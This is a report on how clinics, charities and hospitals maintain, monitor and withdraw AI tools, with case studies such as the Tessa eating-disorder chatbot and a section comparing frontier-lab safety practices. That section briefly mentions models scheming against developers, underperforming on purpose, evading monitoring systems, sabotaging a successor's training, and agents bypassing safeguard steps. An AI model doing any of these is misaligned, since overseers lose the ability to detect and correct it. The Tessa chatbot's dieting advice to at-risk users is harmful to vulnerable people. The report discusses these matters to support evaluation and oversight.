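The standard account of why health organisations give up on technology is the NASSS framework, which Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published in 2017 in *Beyond adoption*. The letters stand for nonadoption, abandonment, and the challenges of scale-up, spread and sustainability. The framework has seven domains. For a chatbot that teaches people about diabetes, they raise questions like these:

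- The condition: do patients' needs differ a lot?
- The technology: does the chatbot work on patients' phones, and who keeps it running?
- The value proposition: is it worth the money to the supplier and to the health service?
- The adopters: will patients and staff use it?
- The organisation: does the health service have the budget and skills to keep it?
- The wider system: do regulators, professional bodies and funding rules allow for it?
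- Adaptation over time: can the chatbot change when treatment or the service changes?

Assessors rate each domain as simple, complicated or complex, where complex means unpredictable and hard to break down into parts. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that programmes with complexity in several domains rarely became part of ordinary care. The framework is useful for planning, and Wang and Wang use it to argue that managers should prepare for possible withdrawal. It is less useful for prediction, because almost any failure will fit at least one of its seven broad domains.

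A diabetes chatbot in South Africa did well in most of these domains. *Evaluating the Implementation of the GREAT4Diabetes WhatsApp Chatbot* found that patients considered it useful and that most had a smartphone and enough data. The evaluation recommended keeping the chatbot, but warned that tight health budgets and complicated decision-making might prevent any immediate long-term commitment.

Health pilots have a reputation for ending when their grants do. This is plausible given how project grants work, but reliable counts are scarce. The same grant often pays for both the pilot and its evaluation, so the researchers tend to leave around the time someone should be recording what happens next.

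A service can also lapse for months and then return. Malawi's health ministry ran a national WhatsApp chatbot during the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Describing a National Chatbot Deployed by the Ministry of Health in Malawi* reports that it was inaccessible on 407 of 1,070 days (38%). On those days, people couldn't use it to get case numbers or report symptoms, but they could see that it wasn't working. If it had kept giving case numbers from months earlier, some people would have relied on the wrong information.

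Loss of funding applies to AI more directly than anything else in the research on apps. An organisation that loses a grant has to find the money elsewhere, switch the system off, or keep paying the subscription but stop checking the system. The last option may well be the most tempting, because it saves staff time and nobody loses a tool they like.

### A hospital chatbot that went out of date

*Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of an organisation abandoning an AI tool. It describes the chatbot that closed in February 2025 at a Southeast Asian hospital with about 2,000 beds, and draws on interviews with 16 people there and the minutes of 19 project meetings. The chatbot let staff look up rosters, drug information, laboratory tests and hospital guidelines on their phones. In a pilot in the emergency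 department, finding out who was on duty took five to 10 seconds with the chatbot, down from two or three minutes.

The hospital launched the chatbot for general use in December 2023 but bought only 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff. It gave many of them to senior doctors, who already had the same information on their office computers. The project team later moved licences to junior doctors and nurses, who spend more of the day on their feet, and both activations and queries rose fourfold.

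Meanwhile the information in the chatbot was getting worse. Each department had to upload and update its own content, which was extra work with no obvious benefit to the people doing it. The agency in charge of the hospital's IT then required approval for every upload, and couldn't keep up with the requests. Around July 2024 the hospital moved its rosters to a new app that couldn't connect to the chatbot. Staff looked up rosters more than anything else, and many active users switched to the new app because they could no longer reach the right person through the chatbot.

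After the first year, the project team compared costs and benefits. The hospital was paying for licences, substantial monthly fees for secure hosting, and staff to support users. These costs were high for a little-used tool that other systems could largely replace. The team recommended closing it, and the hospital's management agreed.

It is impossible to tell from this case how much a lack of maintenance contributed, because the licence policy and the competing systems would have hurt the chatbot anyway. But unpaid upkeep clearly played a part, even in a large hospital with its own innovation team. The direct result was that the chatbot became less useful. Staff noticed the fault and stopped using the chatbot before it did any recorded damage, and Yeow and colleagues do not describe any injury to a patient. This is some evidence against a link between poor maintenance and harm.

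They could notice because a roster error is obvious as soon as someone phones the wrong doctor. The chatbot also held drug information and clinical guidelines, where an outdated answer can look the same as a current one. A junior doctor who got last year's dosing advice might have no reason to doubt it. The worrying period is therefore the seven months or so between the loss of the rosters and the shutdown, when the chatbot was still available and people knew that updates were late or missing.

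American hospitals seem to drop AI tools for similar reasons. In *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review), technology leaders at several health systems describe giving up tools that patients ignored or that the record-system supplier Epic had made redundant. Examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI fall-detection cameras at Renown. Wang and Wang also cite a large health system that had retired two of the 10 clinical AI tools it deployed.

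### An X-ray tool that staff had come to use

Withdrawing a tool is harder when people think it works. An NHS trust with several sites used AI to sort chest X-rays. Togher, Dean and colleagues (2024) surveyed staff about what appears to be the same tool and reported that it flagged signs of possible lung cancer so that patients could have a CT scan the same day. The trust later withdrew the tool, and Packer, Dean and colleagues (2026) surveyed the staff two months afterwards for *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology*.

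Of the 187 people contacted, 40 replied (21.4%). Of those, 70% thought AI benefited patients, about the same as in the three surveys from before and during the tool's use. Another question found that 35% reported a logistical burden, up from 26% late in the tool's use, but this was 14 people in both surveys. The percentage rose because fewer people answered the later survey, so it is weak evidence that withdrawing the tool created extra work.

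Some staff were relieved by the change, partly because they no longer had to deal with worried patients whom the AI had marked for an urgent scan. Others felt that patients had lost something. Only five of the people who interpret X-rays replied, and two of them were disappointed. One said they had grown reliant on the tool.

That last remark matters, although it comes from one person. If radiologists look less carefully because they expect the AI to catch a tumour, they may miss more for a while after losing the tool than they did before they had it. A survey of opinions can't show whether this happened. That would require comparing how long patients with lung cancer waited for a scan, and how many cancers radiologists missed, before, during and after the tool's use.

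Packer and colleagues propose that organisations withdraw AI in three phases: an assessment beforehand, a gradual transition, and support for staff afterwards. For a small clinic, this could simply mean telling everyone the withdrawal date, checking who depends on the tool, and reading a few more notes than usual in the first weeks without it. Nobody has tested whether the protocol prevents harm.

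### Systems that stay in use without support

Apps that remain available without updates may be a bigger safety concern than apps that disappear. Of the 45 cancer apps that Färnqvist and colleagues could still find, 20 had received no update in 2023 or 2024. *mHealth Apps for Dementia Caregivers* examined 10 apps from 2012 to 2017 that were still available. Only one still received regular updates, six had stopped receiving them after an average of five years, and three had never been updated.

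Many abandoned apps are probably harmless. A breathing exercise from 2014 works as well now as it did then, and the date of the last update doesn't show whether the content was ever any good. The risk is greater when the advice depends on facts that change or when the software holds private data. Larsen and colleagues warned in 2016 that consumers may be left with "defunct apps" that lack critical updates.

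AI systems vary in how likely they are to end up in this state:

| Type of system | What happens when support ends | How the organisation finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription product on the vendor's servers | It stops when the vendor turns off the servers | At once, because nobody can log in |
| Subscription product whose vendor has cut its spending | It keeps working, with slower fixes and less testing | Perhaps never, unless someone checks the output or asks |
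| Model that the organisation runs on its own computer | It keeps working without security fixes | Only if someone looks for updates |
| Chatbot that depends on documents the organisation uploads | It keeps answering from old documents | When a user spots a wrong answer |

A small clinic that subscribes to an AI scribe is fairly well protected against the most obvious kind of vendor failure, because the scribe stops working when the servers are shut off. A phone app may keep running for years after its developer abandons it.

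A charity with its own advice chatbot is more exposed. Suppose a one-year grant pays a staff member to load the chatbot with the current rules on housing benefit. When the grant ends, nobody cancels the subscription because it costs only £30 a month. The next spring, the government changes the rates. The chatbot keeps giving the old ones in the same fluent, confident style, and people who rely on it may claim too little or miss a deadline. The charity would have done less harm if it had replaced the chatbot with a phone number the day the grant ended.

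That is only true if there is something to fall back on. If the phone line has a three-week queue, an outdated chatbot that is right nine times out of ten might still help more people than it hurts. The charity would have to compare the harm from wrong answers with the harm from no answer, which requires checking some of the answers. A light check of the facts that change every year, such as benefit rates, would take an hour or two and remove much of the risk. Deciding in advance when to stop makes it easier to switch the chatbot off if nobody has time for this check.

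What organisations do when the money for upkeep runs out matters a great deal for safety. If they shut the system down in an orderly way, they mostly just lose its benefits, but if they keep using it unchecked, it can cause harm. The studies of apps count how many products vanish and how many go without updates, but not how many people still rely on the ones without updates. There seems to be no such count for AI systems in clinics, charities or small firms either. An organisation can start its own record by listing the AI tools it pays for and the date someone last checked each one.

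## Which safety practices of frontier AI labs work in a small organisation?

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, spend far more on safety than any clinic or charity could, and they publish a fair amount about their practices. Not all of these practices suit a small organisation, because the labs designed many of them for dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and some need access that no customer has.

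### What labs do before and after release

Labs test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, self-improvement and scheming (a model secretly working against its developers' intentions) among the areas that outside organisations evaluate. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave these organisations early versions of the model. Some also got versions with fewer safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with a pathogen may still be capable of helping. Others could read the model's chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem), because this can reveal that the model is doing badly on purpose. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received similar access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

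Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a system fail. It can be anything from fairly cheap to very expensive. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. At the expensive end, before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it for harmful uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the major labs could repeat this, so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead.

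A lab can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group of users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which OpenAI first gave to a limited number of its own staff. They saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests. The published account is also an example of incident reporting, since other developers can learn from it.

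After deploying a model, labs monitor requests and the actions of AI agents for misuse and unwanted behaviour. They also write safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they will evaluate and reduce severe risks. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines a "High" level of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Some labs then publish reports arguing that the risk from a particular model is acceptable. METR (2026) reviewed part of one such report from Anthropic, on whether a model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research.

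### Outside assessors inside the labs

The newest practice is to let outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so someone independent should see the evidence and report on it.

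According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment, desks, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

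OpenAI began a similar programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research is looking at whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training.
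- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the programme falls well short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. Apollo, for instance, can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

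Embedded evaluation is expensive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, or two years of one expert's time, for a single pilot. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

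### Which practices a small deployer can copy

Labs rarely publish what each practice costs, so the costs below are rough judgements from the staff and equipment involved.

| Practice | Risk it addresses at a lab | Access to the model | Fixed cost | At a small deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and risk evaluations | A model helps someone build a weapon, or evades human control | Unreleased versions, versions without safeguards, chain of thought | Very high: specialists, test suites, computing | Not at all |
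| Adversarial testing | Users, or the model itself, get around the safeguards | Ordinary access for some tests, internal systems or retraining for others | From a few weeks of one person's time to a very large project | Reduced: an afternoon of difficult cases |
| Staged release | A failure that the tests missed reaches everyone at once | Control over who can use the system | Low | Whole: one doctor uses it first |
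| Usage monitoring | Customers misuse the model, or an agent takes harmful actions | Logs of requests and actions, often chain of thought | High: software, and staff to investigate alerts | Reduced: someone counts corrections, complaints and faults |
| Incident reporting | The same failure happens again | None to record an incident, detailed logs to explain it | Low for recording, higher for investigation | Whole for recording, reduced for investigation |
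| Written safety framework | Commercial pressure leads the company to accept a danger it would once have refused | None to write it, test results to apply it | Moderate: staff time to write it and follow it | Reduced: a page of rules on when to stop |
| Outside assessors | The company overlooks or plays down its own risks | Close to an employee's | Very high | Not at all in this form |

A clinic can't evaluate a frontier model, but two of OpenAI's cheaper methods would suit it quite well. One is what OpenAI calls expert probing, in which specialists try a model on tasks from their own work. OpenAI asked a panel of experts to bring their own biology scenarios to GPT-5 and score how much it would help a novice. A doctor could test an AI scribe in a similar way by acting out half a dozen awkward consultations, such as one where the patient corrects a drug name halfway through or a daughter interprets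 for her father. This takes an afternoon and needs no special access.

The other method is the review OpenAI used for gpt-oss, in which outsiders examined the developer's tests instead of repeating them. A clinic could ask the vendor which patients, accents and types of appointment it tested the scribe on, and check whether they include patients like its own. This requires a vendor willing to answer and someone at the clinic who can spot a weak answer.

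### Stanford's framework as a middle case

Stanford Health Care is a large hospital system that mostly uses other companies' language models, which puts it somewhere between a lab and a small clinic. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe how it monitors them. The framework has three parts:

- System integrity: does the system run without errors, and has a change in the surrounding IT broken anything?
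- Performance: does it stay accurate as medical practice, and therefore the data, change?
- Impact: does it still benefit clinicians and patients?

For each system, Stanford writes a plan that says which measures to track, when to review them, who must act if they change, and what that person should do. This is useful for an organisation of any size, because it discourages people from collecting numbers that nobody will use. A clinic's plan could be one sentence: "On the first Monday of the month, the manager counts the serious errors that doctors have recorded, and if there are more than two, we stop using the scribe for new patients until the vendor explains them." The limit of two is an example, and a busy clinic would need a different one.

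*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford maintains ChatEHR, a system that lets language models work with a patient's whole record. Some of its uses are automations that perform one fixed task, such as checking whether a patient is eligible for transfer. For each automation, Stanford builds a set of test cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on. Staff rerun these tests whenever the underlying model changes or its maker retires it. They also extract data again for some of the same patients and compare it with the original, which can reveal a broken connection or a change in how people fill in the record. Clinicians mark whether they agree with the output, and their judgements become new test cases.

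The chat window was harder to monitor because users can ask it anything, and no test set could cover every question. Stanford therefore sorts the logs into common tasks, collects thumbs up or down from users, and checks summaries for claims that the patient's record doesn't support. Shah and colleagues estimate that each summary contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it). These averages don't measure how many of the errors could have hurt a patient.

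Stanford ran this check on a tenth of the about 23,000 sessions from the first three months. Reading those 2,300 sessions by hand, at 10 minutes each, would take nearly 400 hours. Stanford instead adapted an existing method that splits each summary into separate facts and compares them with the record. A clinic could not easily set up such a method.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of Keyes and colleagues' paper, gives two examples of reviews that led to action. After a review of a language model that identifies hospital patients who might benefit from hospice care, Stanford expanded its use. A review of a model for peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) found that staff weren't following up as planned. Stanford changed the workflow, and more patients got the recommended tests. This evidence is second-hand and comes from a company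 with services to sell, but the artery example is still useful because a test of the model's accuracy alone would have missed the problem with follow-up.

The same summary assigns system integrity to engineers, performance to data scientists and informaticists, and impact to analysts and the managers who own each tool. A small clinic is unlikely to employ any of these people except the manager. Some of the work doesn't need them:

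| Part | What Stanford does | What needs a data science team | What a clinic can do without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Logs delays and errors, and compares new data with old | Building the logs and the comparison | Write down when the scribe fails or part of a note goes missing |
| Performance | Reruns test cases, collects clinicians' judgements, estimates error rates | Building the test sets, sorting the chat logs, estimating error rates | Record the serious errors that doctors correct, and replay a few test recordings after an update |
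| Impact | Counts how often staff use the output and act on it | Connecting usage data to patients' records | Ask whether doctors finish their notes sooner and whether anyone follows up the patients it flags |

Keyes and colleagues list the effort and cost of monitoring as a challenge for health systems with limited resources. But Stanford's staffing overstates what a clinic would need, because Stanford built ChatEHR itself and did work that a vendor would do for its subscribers. Stanford Medicine names 12 people, besides the project's leaders, who worked on a single tool that screens patients for transfer to another unit. Most of them were presumably building and connecting the tool.

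### Simplifying the practices

The case for simplifying safety practices is that a crude check catches the worst failures and is much better than none. Large institutions already simplify. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* team looked for an initial set of measures for its AI scribe that was feasible and covered immediate priorities such as safety, fairness and the effect on staff's work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists signals that a hospital could review weekly or monthly, and again after an incident or update. They include how often clinicians override the AI, how many IT tickets it causes, and reports of near misses. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform on which clinicians agree or disagree with a result, correct it, and say why they were unsure. If performance falls below a limit, the hospital keeps the model running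 but hides its results from clinicians while staff test it again. If that doesn't solve the problem, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

Some of these practices would transfer easily. A clinic can count overrides with a tally sheet, and one doctor can try an AI scribe before the others do. Returning to an earlier version is harder with a subscription product, but the clinic can go back to typing notes.

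A simplified check gives much less assurance, however. One of Stanford's pilots was about the size of a small clinic, with three doctors using summaries written by a language model for 29 patients over six weeks. Even if none of the 29 summaries had contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still have been as high as 10%. A pilot of this size is a good way to find out that a tool is useless or badly connected, but it provides little evidence that the tool is safe.

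There is also little evidence on how well reduced versions work. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of monitoring methods, found relatively little evidence or guidance on how to put those methods into practice. Even well-funded hospitals often settle for basic monitoring. A doctor at a large academic health system described to Owens and colleagues a routine of putting a tool into use and checking at some later point whether its performance matches what the developer originally published. A clinic that copied this routine would be relying on a check that nobody has shown to be adequate.

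### Costs that don't shrink

The opposing view is that simplifying these practices removes the parts that matter, because useful monitoring takes a minimum amount of skilled work, however small the organisation. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organisations that assign a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional to each model. It adds that most health systems aren't yet staffed or funded for comprehensive monitoring. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* recommends that health systems adopting AI check whether they have the data science capacity for tasks such as local validation and monitoring.

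Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR will save Stanford $6 million in its first year. It had 1,075 trained users, so they account for at most about $5,600 each, since some of the savings come from the automations. A clinic with three doctors saving at that rate would save about $17,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for a data scientist.

Large organisations can also share checks between tools. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring a capability, such as summarising, across every task that uses it. Software screens the outputs first, and people read only the cases it flags. This helps a hospital with many tools, but not a clinic whose only AI tool is a scribe.

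This argument is convincing for capability evaluations, outside assessors and the statistical side of performance monitoring. It is weak for staged release, incident logs and rules on when to stop, which need authority and a little time but hardly any equipment. A three-doctor clinic may even do these better than a lab, since everyone who uses the scribe can easily meet to discuss it.

Some skilled work could also be packaged as a product. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) presents a tool that estimates the uncertainty of a radiology AI's output for each scan and alerts the clinician. It doesn't need access to the internals of the commercial system it checks. So far the researchers have applied it only to models that detect brain bleeds, and a clinic using an AI scribe would need a quite different tool.

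### Different risks

A third group would say that small organisations shouldn't copy the labs at all, because labs are worried about catastrophes and not the everyday errors that concern a clinic, such as a scribe leaving out a patient's allergy. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise inside the lab, long before release. For example, a model might sabotage the training of its successor. No clinic could detect this, and a clinic would waste its one free afternoon a month by asking its scribe about pathogens.

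Capability evaluations and outside assessments are the two practices a clinic can't do at all, but it mostly doesn't need them. If a lab's model is dangerous, the clinic is no worse protected than anyone else, and its own testing wouldn't help.

But a method designed for one risk can work for another. Adversarial testing, for example, isn't unique to AI labs. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that hospitals have long used deliberately difficult scenarios to train staff for emergencies. They also describe silent trials, pilots and gradual rollouts as normal steps for a health product approaching release. Apollo points out in its post that many risks depend on the "procedures, controls, and norms around a model" as much as on the model. This is also true outside the labs. In a clinic, the risk depends partly on whether doctors read the drafts and whether the receptionist knows whom to tell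 about a wrong one.

A small organisation's risks also become more like a frontier lab's once its AI product can act. A scribe only drafts notes, but an agent that orders blood tests could repeat an order or find a way around a step meant to stop it. OpenAI saw new failures in its long-running model partly because such a model is persistent and has more chances to take an unwanted action. OpenAI responded by starting with a few users and cutting off access when something unexpected happened, and a clinic with an agent would have good reason to do the same.

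### What the deployer inherits from the lab

A small deployer benefits from some of the labs' work without copying it. If an AI scribe runs on a frontier model, the lab has tested that model for dangerous abilities, trained it to refuse some harmful requests, and perhaps fixed faults that other customers reported. This work probably matters more to a charity with a public chatbot than to a clinic, because anyone can type anything into the chatbot, including a request for ways to hurt themselves.

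The safety report for Google's Gemini 4 includes tests on consumer health questions and high-risk situations, according to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work for Google. Deployers can also use public test results. Stanford used initial results from MedHELM, a set of 37 benchmarks covering work such as writing notes and communicating with patients, to help choose models for ChatEHR.

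These protections depend on how the vendor uses the model. If the vendor sends requests through the lab's own service, the lab can usually watch for misuse and block it. If the vendor or the charity downloads an open model and runs it on its own server, the lab can't see how it is used. Retraining the model may also weaken its safeguards, a danger OpenAI examined when it retrained gpt-oss.

The deployer inherits no assurance that the product works for its own patients or clients. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that testing at the product stage depends entirely on what the product is for. A lab that tests a model on medical questions hasn't tested whether a particular AI scribe can follow a patient with a strong accent while a child cries in the room. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, similarly says of agents that an evaluator who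 tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it.

The remaining gap can be large. Stanford's staff chose carefully among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and still found an average of more than two unsupported claims per summary. The labs' safety tests weren't designed to prevent those errors.

The lab's tests also apply to a particular version of a model. A clinic that wants to rely on them needs to know which model its scribe uses and when the vendor last changed it. The audit by Fox and colleagues suggests that this is hard to find out.

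## Which maintenance duties should fall on the vendor?

A charity that doesn't know when its vendor last changed a product may end up offering the public something it never agreed to. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, says this happened with its chatbot, Tessa.

### The Tessa chatbot

Researchers at several universities built the chatbot Tessa, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), to help prevent eating disorders. It picked its replies from a decision tree of prewritten answers. After a clinical trial with good results, NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not for people who seemed to have one already. The software company Cass ran the chatbot. NEDA paid nothing for the service, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023).

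Later in 2022 Cass added generative AI, which let Tessa compose new answers. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, says this was part of a "systems upgrade" that NEDA's contract covered. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would have refused it. In a statement to Cheddar News for *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*, NEDA said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Both could be sincere if the contract allowed upgrades without saying which kinds.

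If NEDA didn't know about the change, it couldn't have told users about it. Rauws said the AI-generated answers came with disclaimers, and that Tessa advised people who asked about losing weight to consult a healthcare provider. That is sensible advice, but a visitor wouldn't learn from it that the researchers had never tested the answer above it.

An earlier warning came in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder charity, reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws said it was one of the prewritten answers, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development, said her team never wrote it. Rauws also said that NEDA reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson didn't know which incident this was. If Rauws is right, somebody at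 NEDA saw the new feature's output months before the scandal and may not have realised where it came from.

In May 2023, news broke that NEDA was closing its helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, according to KFF Health News. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, then tried NEDA's chatbot, Tessa. It suggested that she lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell posted about this online and sent NEDA screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours. Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that NEDA said the chatbot "may have given" harmful information. NEDA told Cheddar News that someone had hacked Tessa, but later blamed Cass's upgrade. Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the university researchers had revalidated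 all its content.

Cass found unhealthy advice in about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged that weekend, or 0.1%, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). Many of the people writing were testing Tessa with questions about dieting, so the rate among ordinary users may have been lower. Thompson said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before then without complaining to NEDA, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's report. Most of the people who raised the alarm were professionals and campaigners, and the press accounts don't identify any patient who got worse because of Tessa. The case is good evidence that an update can change a product without the deployer noticing, but weaker evidence that the change hurt anyone.

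The original version wasn't entirely safe either. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never purely rule-based, because it included a proprietary AI algorithm. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!"

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

NEDA could have caught the problem itself, but not easily by sampling. If 0.1% of messages were harmful, a random sample of 150 would have had only a 14% chance of including one. A dozen leading questions each month would have worked much better, since Maxwell got dieting tips soon after asking how Tessa helped people with eating disorders. But NEDA had no particular reason to test Tessa because it believed the chatbot could only give approved answers, a belief Cass could have corrected with one email.

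This is the core of the case for vendor duties. In accident law, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Applied to AI upkeep, and assuming that the vendor and its customers would do a check equally well, the vendor should do it if

V < N × D,

where V is what the check costs the vendor, N is the number of customers, and D is what it costs each customer.

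Many checks take far less total work if the vendor does them once than if each customer repeats them. Suppose a vendor supplies an AI scribe to 500 small clinics. If each clinic reads 150 notes after an update, at 10 minutes a note, the clinics spend 12,500 hours in total. The vendor could read 3,000 notes in 500 hours, or one hour per clinic, and learn far more about rare errors than any one clinic could from 150.

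The vendor also sees problems sooner. If the scribe makes a particular dangerous error once in 1,000 notes, a clinic with 40 notes a week will see it about twice a year and probably dismiss it as a fluke. The 500 clinics produce 20,000 notes a week, with about 20 of these errors. If clinics report even a quarter of them, the vendor can spot the pattern within a week and warn everyone.

Some duties have to fall on the vendor because no one else can carry them out. A clinic can't announce an update it doesn't know about, patch the vendor's servers or restore last month's version of a subscription product.

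### Where the vendor is the wrong choice

The argument is weaker for checks that depend on what happens on the deployer's side. When UW Health's notes lost their diagnosis lists, the cause was how the hospital had connected the scribe, and tests of the scribe alone would have missed it. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations. A vendor may know that a doctor changed a dose in the draft, but not whether the patient later came to harm.

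The vendor may also fail to recognise harm. According to the Wall Street Journal's report on Tessa, losing one to two pounds a week is generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. A general safety test could therefore have passed Tessa's advice to lose weight at that rate, but the advice would have alarmed anyone who worked with anorexia patients. The researchers had that expertise, but Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in Tessa's development. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, the designers' study, describes writing out conversations and then refining them based on what users type. That work needs someone who knows the subject for as long as the chatbot is in use.

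Vendors also have a reason to report well of their products. When The Wall Street Journal first asked Rauws whether Cass had added AI to Tessa, he said that some of the company's chatbots had generative features but not whether Tessa did. Stanford HAI proposes that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. Because vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work, it adds that an independent body may have to oversee the monitoring, and it suggests the American College of Radiology for radiology tools. (The brief's authors helped develop a monitoring tool of this kind, so they aren't neutral about the need for one.)

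Taking these limits into account, a reasonable division of the work would look like this:

| Duty | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Announce changes in advance and show a version number | Vendor | Nobody else knows |
| Retest general accuracy after each update | Vendor | One test serves every customer |
| Warn all customers about a serious error that one reports | Vendor | It hears from all of them |
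| Patch the vendor's own servers | Vendor | Nobody else has access |
| Try the cases that matter most locally | Deployer | It knows its patients or clients |
| Check that staff still read the drafts | Deployer | The vendor can't see how carefully they read |
| Stop using the system | Deployer, with the vendor's help to leave | The deployer answers for its own service |
| Judge whether the vendor's results are credible | An independent body | The vendor has an interest, and the deployer lacks the skills |

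For Tessa, Cass would have had to announce the generative feature and NEDA would then have had to test it with questions about dieting, because neither step would have been enough alone.

### European Union law

The EU's AI Act divides the work in a similar way, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that sorts job applications or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. These rules would usually cover a small firm that screens applicants with AI, but generally not a clinic whose AI scribe only drafts notes. Drafting notes isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the scribe usually isn't a medical device that needs outside assessment.

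AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to judge whether the system still complies with the Act. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. The provider needs a written monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The data may come from deployers or other sources. A vendor that relies on whatever data its customers send will probably hear most from large hospitals, so it could miss a decline in performance that affects only small clinics.

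The deployer has duties of its own. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires it to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system on the basis of those instructions
- suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk
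- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

Small deployers are not exempt. An organisation that assigns nobody to check a high-risk system would be breaking the law once Article 26 applies. But the logging duty may require little of an organisation that uses a subscription product, because the vendor often controls the logs.

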